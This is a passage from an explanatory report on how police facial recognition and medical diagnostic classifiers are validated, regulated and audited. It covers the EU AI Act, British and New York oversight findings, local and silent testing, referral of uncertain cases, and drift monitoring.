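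Thompson said he planned to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. Around the end of October 2026, Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* still reported the April dismissal as the outcome.

### The Detroit settlement

Thompson's settlement gave him money, but an American settlement also changed what police may do. In 2020, officers in Detroit arrested Robert Williams outside his home after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph with a picture of a man stealing watches. The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and accepted new rules:

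- Police may not arrest anyone on the basis of a face search alone.
- They may not put a person in a photo line-up on the basis of a face search alone, without independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
- Officers must have training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

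A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The line-up rule addresses the weakness of the eyewitness evidence against Robert Dillon in Florida, but the agreement binds only Detroit.

### The EU's limits

The EU's AI Act has restricted police use of live face recognition since February 2025. Police may use real-time remote biometric identification in public places only to look for victims of certain crimes or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing such use. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases, police may start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

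British practice would break these rules. The Act allows the technology only to confirm the identity of specifically targeted individuals. The Metropolitan Police's hotspot watchlists averaged about 15,500 people between September 2024 and May 2025, and can include people suspected of theft, fraud or immigration offences.

The Act also bars anyone from acting on a match from a remote biometric system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate, so it may not apply where a mistake matters most. The requirement is one of the duties for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act itself, such as biometric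 identification, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

A separate article of the Act entitles people to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. Someone arrested after a face match could use this right, unless the law makes an exception. Most patients could not, because the right covers only the uses on the Act's list, and most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. It is also doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before the postponed rules apply.

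### The promised British statute

The British government consulted on a law for police facial recognition from December 2025 to February 2026 and received 13,845 responses. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a statute with specific powers and duties, and a single independent oversight body. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says police could use the technology only where they believe wanted people might be present. If a force broke the rules, the new body could ask a court to stop it from using the technology. Police and private companies, including shops, would each have a statutory code.

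Big Brother Watch wants LFR reserved for the most serious cases. The government disagrees and says the seriousness of the crime should be one factor among several. It also plans to use LFR for general immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*.

The framework is not yet law. It is due to form part of a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not put before Parliament by 17 November. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked which safeguards would be in the statute and which in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money. On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an investigation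 into police technology, including whether it delivers the benefits that police expect (*New inquiry*, 2026).

The Home Office's announcement describes how the new body could act against a police force but does not mention compensation for people the police wrongly stop.

### The patient and the passer-by

Under present English law, a misdiagnosed patient and a wrongly stopped passer-by would bring quite different claims.

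| | Misdiagnosed patient | Wrongly stopped passer-by |
|---|---|---|
| Usual defendant | Hospital trust | Police force |
| Main claim | Negligence | False imprisonment |
| What the claimant must prove | Substandard care that caused harm | That police detained him |
| Main defence | Other responsible doctors would have done the same | Officers had lawful grounds |
| Usual time limit | Three years from learning of the harm | Six years, or one year for a human rights claim |

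The passer-by starts with a legal advantage, because police have to justify detaining him and he doesn't have to prove injury. But arresting the wrong man is still lawful if the officer has reasonable grounds to suspect him and good reason to think the arrest necessary. Under Metropolitan Police policy, officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, which should make an arrest based only on an alert harder to defend. If an officer only asks questions and the man is free to leave, he has no claim for false imprisonment. Even a successful claim over a 20-minute stop may bring in less than a lawyer would charge.

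A patient's claim can be worth far more, since it can cover lost earnings and years of care. But she has to find out that someone made a mistake, pay for expert evidence and overcome the causation rule that defeated the claimant in *Gregg v Scott*. She may also be able to sue the maker under product liability law. In Great Britain the EU directive doesn't apply, and lawyers disagree about whether the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software sold on its own.

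Alvi Choudhury is claiming damages from both Thames Valley Police, which ran the face search, and Hampshire Constabulary, which arrested him. Biometric Update mentions no claim against the company that made the software, although Thames Valley Police acknowledged in writing that the software might be biased.

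## Validation and oversight, and whether they work

Alvi Choudhury may win damages for his arrest, but a court can act only after the harm is done. Hospitals and police forces also have safeguards meant to catch errors earlier. Some apply before a classifier is used, such as a test on local patients, and others during use, such as the rule that detectives must find other evidence before acting on a face match. It is usually easy to find out whether a safeguard exists on paper, but much harder to tell whether staff follow it or whether it prevents errors.

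### Reporting standards

A reporting standard is a checklist of what a paper must disclose so that readers can judge the study. Medicine has several for AI, including these four:

| Standard | Kind of study | One thing the paper must report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or testing a prediction model | What the developers did about fairness between groups |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Testing diagnostic accuracy | Where the test data came from |
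| DECIDE-AI (2022) | First small-scale use with real patients | How often users agreed with the software |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trial | Which version of the software the trial used |

Journals can require authors to complete the checklist, but few do. Martindale and colleagues (2024) examined 65 randomised trials of medical AI and found that only 3 of the 52 journals that published them endorsed or required CONSORT-AI. Even so, the typical paper reported 90% of the items. An earlier review by Plana and colleagues (2022) found that none of 41 trials fully met the standard and that 38 did not assess poor or missing input data. In the Thai eye clinics, a trial with that omission would not have accounted for a fifth of the photographs.

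Martindale and colleagues also found that papers often left out the algorithm's version. A hospital that doesn't know the version can't tell whether it is buying the software the trial tested. A complete checklist can show a hospital whether all the test images came from one make of scanner, but it doesn't make the product accurate.

### Testing on local patients

A hospital can test a product on its own past scans, for which the diagnoses are already known. In 2023, de Vries and colleagues did this with a commercial breast screening program and the records of 55,916 women from one British region. At the threshold chosen beforehand, the program would have recalled 48% of the women in the test for further examination, whereas radiologists had recalled 5%. Adjusting the threshold to the local scans lowered the program's figure to 13%. Upgrading the mammography machines' software roughly tripled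 the program's recall rate, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version.

With those thresholds, the program flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that radiologists had found and 47 of 138 interval cancers. Radiologists might not have acted on those 47 alerts. But without the local test, the hospitals would have started with a program that recalled nearly half of all women.

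A small hospital may not have enough patients to test a program locally. If 0.6% of screened women have cancer, the hospital needs about 10,000 scans to include 60 cancers. If the program finds 54 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%. The FDA regulates the companies that make devices and generally doesn't require hospitals to repeat the companies' tests.

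### Running the software silently

In a silent trial, the software analyses data from new patients as they arrive, but doctors don't see the results. The software therefore can't mislead them, and researchers can later compare its output with the diagnoses. Unlike a test on past scans, a silent trial also exposes practical faults, such as images in the wrong format.

Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran a silent trial of a model that reads ultrasound scans to predict which babies with swollen kidneys have an obstruction. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the babies' ages, the share of obstructions on each side and the image format had all changed. After they corrected the problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. This is only one model, but the hospital caught its failure before it could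 affect a patient's care.

Police could get less than hospitals from a silent trial, in which nobody acts on the system's output. It would spare people false stops, but the cameras would still scan everyone who passed. Officers also couldn't confirm anyone's identity without stopping them, so the force would need to measure accuracy with volunteers.

### Testing each group

An average error rate can hide a high rate in one group, so testers also need results by sex, age and ethnicity. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all police forces to test routinely for bias, whether it comes from the design of the technology, the training data or the make-up of the watchlist. A vendor can test for bias from the design and training data, but only the force can test for bias from the watchlist, because it chooses who goes on it.

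The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia to replace Cognitec's and says the new one has no statistically significant bias. The strength of that finding depends on the size of the test. If testers run 300 searches for people of one group who are not in the database and get no false matches, the false match rate for that group could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, 10,000 such searches a year would produce 100 false matches. The Home Office says the results will inform operational settings and operator training, so police still have to choose a threshold.

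### How police got the looser threshold back

In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the National Physical Laboratory had found that the Cognitec search gave more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but lowered it again within weeks. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, according to NPCC documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

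That drop could reflect fewer false leads, more missed matches, or both. In the laboratory's test, a threshold as high as 0.9 still found 92% of the people who were in the database. If police pictures had given the same results and the new threshold was no higher, a 14% match rate would imply that at most about 15% of searches were for people in the database, and that at least 41 of the original 56 percentage points were false leads. But police often search with poorer pictures than the laboratory's, so the higher threshold may also have rejected many correct matches. The inspectorate found that successful matches did fall, but the percentages aren't enough to work out by how much.

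Police forces could have estimated how many correct leads they lost by checking a sample of the searches that no longer gave a match, to see whether the suggested person was the right one. Wilding and Boffey describe no such check. The criminologist Pete Fussey asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. Nobody can answer his question without such an estimate.

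Police chiefs had known about the bias for about 14 months before the regulator learned of it, so the regulator had no chance to intervene in that time. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney said that her office had found out only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. In November 2026 police were still trialling the replacement, and the policing inspectorate recommended that the Home Office have a new national system in place by December 2027.

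### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A classifier doesn't have to decide every case. It can handle those with very high or very low scores and refer the rest to a doctor. The share it decides is called its coverage. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier scores 1,000 scans, and calls a scan positive if it scores above 0.5:

| Score | Scans | With disease | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 700 | 14 | 14 missed |
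| 0.1 to 0.3 | 120 | 24 | 24 missed |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 20 missed |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 | 24 | 16 false alarms |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 40 | 32 | 8 false alarms |
| Above 0.9 | 50 | 49 | 1 false alarm |

If the classifier decides everything, it makes 83 errors. The hospital could instead refer the scans that score between 0.3 and 0.7, or widen the range to between 0.1 and 0.9:

| Scores referred | Coverage | Errors among decided scans | Total errors if doctors get 10% of referred scans wrong | Total errors if doctors get 30% wrong |
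|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83 (8.3%) | 83 | 83 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 91% | 47 (5.2%) | 56 | 74 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 75% | 15 (2.0%) | 40 | 90 |

A supplier that advertised only the classifier's 2.0% error rate would be leaving out the hard cases it had passed to someone else. If doctors got 30% of those wrong, the hospital would make more errors than it would by letting the classifier decide everything. A hospital should refer a scan when

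m > h + r

Here m is the classifier's chance of error on that scan, h is the doctor's, and r is the cost of the doctor's time divided by the cost of an error. The rule assigns the same cost to missed disease and false alarms, though they are seldom equally harmful.

In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic classifier and when to defer to a doctor. On stored British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading, missed cancers at the same rate, and cut doctors' workload by 66%. The decisions were simulated, and doctors might read differently if they knew they were getting only the difficult scans.

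Referral also can't catch errors the classifier makes with high confidence. In the example, 14 of the 15 errors that remain under the widest referral are people with the disease whose scans scored below 0.1. Distribution shift can make this worse, since a network may give confident scores to images unlike any in its training data.

### Watching for drift

The simplest monitoring tracks figures the hospital already records, such as the share of scans flagged or rejected each week. This would have revealed the threefold rise in recalls after the mammography upgrade. Staff can also compare the scores with biopsy results, though for missed cancers these may take years to arrive.

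Nguyen and colleagues designed a monitor to work without diagnoses. It uses many alternative versions of the classifier that fit the training data about as well as the one in use. The program runs them on batches of familiar patients and records the largest disagreement with the classifier in use for each batch. It then sets an alarm level that only, say, 5% of familiar batches exceed. If the largest disagreement was usually below 8% but reaches 15% on this month's patients, the program raises an alarm, because the training data no longer determine how to classify them.

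This approach can avoid raising an alarm over harmless changes. If the hospital starts to see more patients of a kind on which all the versions agree, the mix of inputs changes but the disagreement does not. But the approach is unreliable if the link between inputs and diagnoses has changed, and it would miss an error that all the versions share. A hospital that checks monthly with a 5% false alarm rate also has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, so someone needs time to investigate.

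### Approving changes in advance

A company that detects drift may want to retrain its model, but the regulator's approval was for the old version. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance asks for a list of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. For example, a company might plan to add images from a new scanner and release the update only if sensitivity stays above 90%. It could then make that change without a new application, but would need one for a change outside the plan.

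How much protection a protocol gives depends on the test it specifies. A retrained network can behave differently even if its test score has not changed, so a hospital should repeat its local test after an update.

In the EU, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to check products. The maker must monitor the device once it is on the market and have significant changes assessed. For systems that keep learning, the AI Act adds an equivalent of the American plans, but its duties for AI in medical devices don't apply until August 2028.

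Britain's 2002 regulations let manufacturers certify much low-risk medical software themselves. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have also had to keep a system for monitoring each device after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days. Reporting helps only if someone connects the incident with the software.

### Corroborating a face match

Under police policies in Britain and New York, a face match is a lead, and an investigator should find evidence linking the person to the crime before making an arrest. Biometric Update's *London Met pilots NEC facial recognition on handheld devices* describes a similar rule for the Metropolitan Police's new phone app, under which a possible match does not by itself establish who someone is.

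Evidence used to confirm a facial recognition match has to be independent of the person's face. Suppose a match has a 10% chance of being right. Detectives then check for a card payment near the scene, which they would find for half of guilty candidates and 1% of innocent ones. If they find one, the chance that the match is right rises to 85%, and if they don't, it falls to about 5%.

New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face search. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he says they were looking for a man of 5 feet 6, so checking his height could have ruled him out. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, he spent two days in custody, and his lawyer says prosecutors continued the case after hearing that he had been nowhere near the scene. A court eventually dismissed the case.

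### What the policing inspectorate found

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) visited seven British forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS's November announcement of its report, describes retrospective facial recognition as valuable when police use it properly. But some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they had to corroborate a match. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action.

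Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. LBC gives the results for England and Wales, which add up to all 43 forces:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had no auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

The figure of two forces makes compliance look worse than it was, because ten others did more than the minimum. Some of the 22 may also have done the audits without reporting them. Even so, 31 of the 43 forces could not show that they had met the requirement.

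A 1% audit can also easily miss misconduct in a force that searches rarely. Suppose officers act improperly after one search in 100. A force that makes 1,000 searches a year would audit 10 of them and have about a 10% chance of finding at least one such case. A force that makes 25,000 searches would audit 250 and have about a 92% chance. A small force could audit every search without much more work.

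The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the Police National Database at about the same time. Biometric Update reports that nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, and that roughly a third of officers did not know that a match falls short of the legal standard for evidence of identification.

Only 13% of eligible users replied, so the percentages may not apply to the rest. People who found the subject important may have been more likely to answer, in which case the true figures could be worse. The survey covered people with access to the database, whereas the inspectors were worried about inexperienced investigators who receive the results. Most of the existing training is for database operators.

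HMICFRS could not be certain whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Forces had reported none by November 2025, but they often lacked records of what their searches had led to. The inspectorate had itself encouraged forces to search more, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. It now wants every force to have a policy by mid-2027 and to collect data on outcomes by the end of that year.

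### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) completed five audits of police facial recognition before turning to the Metropolitan Police. Its report, *Facial recognition in policing*, found that forces generally had a lawful basis for their work but needed to make significant improvements. It identified urgent problems with senior oversight, staff training, records, and checks for accuracy and bias. Compliance was generally worse for retrospective searches than for live ones, although live cameras attract far more public attention.

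Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that forces fully accepted 93 of the 107 recommendations and partly accepted the other 14. Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the national database. Accepting a recommendation does not show that a force has acted on it, so the ICO will need to check later whether practice has changed.

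In its audit of the Metropolitan Police, the ICO made 18 recommendations on retrospective facial recognition searches, three of them urgent, and 11 on live cameras, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The force did not officially record how many staff had completed its live facial recognition training. The ICO still rated both uses "reasonable". That rating covers whether the force has procedures for complying with data protection law, so a force could earn it even if its software missed half of the people on the watchlist.

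### Searches in New York

In August 2025, the Legal Aid Society asked the inspector general for the New York Police Department (NYPD) to investigate, in *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies*. The resulting report came out on 17 November 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*, the department largely complied with the city's law on surveillance technology but broke some of its own policies.

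NYPD policy requires a second person to review each possible facial recognition match and a supervisor to approve it before an investigator receives the name. About 33% of the searches that the Intelligence Division recorded in 2024 and 2025 had no supervisory review. This figure doesn't cover the 26,000 searches that a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, made in 2025. The inspector general thought the written requirement was ambiguous, so some staff may not have known they were breaking it.

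The logs also listed 98 approved requests to search photographs held outside the department, all of them sent to US Customs and Border Protection. They contained no refusals and little explanation for the approvals. An auditor couldn't tell from these records whether the approvals were justified.

The NYPD had no routine way of reviewing new NIST tests of its algorithms either, even though a vendor's update can change both their overall accuracy and how much accuracy differs between groups. The department's software also let staff edit faces with a paintbrush tool before searching, which department policy didn't permit. Officials said current staff do not edit faces extensively.

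In 2022 the inspector general could not audit the NYPD's facial recognition searches, partly because of how staff had altered the original pictures, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys*. The NYPD rejected recommendations about this at the time. A 2025 city law now requires it to keep both the original and the altered pictures and to audit its facial recognition every year.

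### Hospitals that check their own software

Evidence on how hospitals monitor AI comes mostly from surveys of the hospitals themselves. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with healthy finances, and those that built their own models, were more likely to have run these tests. The shares were higher in a federal survey for 2024, at about four-fifths for accuracy and three-quarters for bias.

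A hospital that tested one model once could give the same survey answer as one that tests all its models every month. The surveys also covered predictive models in general, such as those that estimate sepsis risk, so the figures for software that reads scans could differ. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, recommended that they monitor AI tools after installing them, but the guidance is voluntary. An inspector could check the survey answers by asking each hospital for the date of its last test, the number of patients in it, and what staff did about the result.
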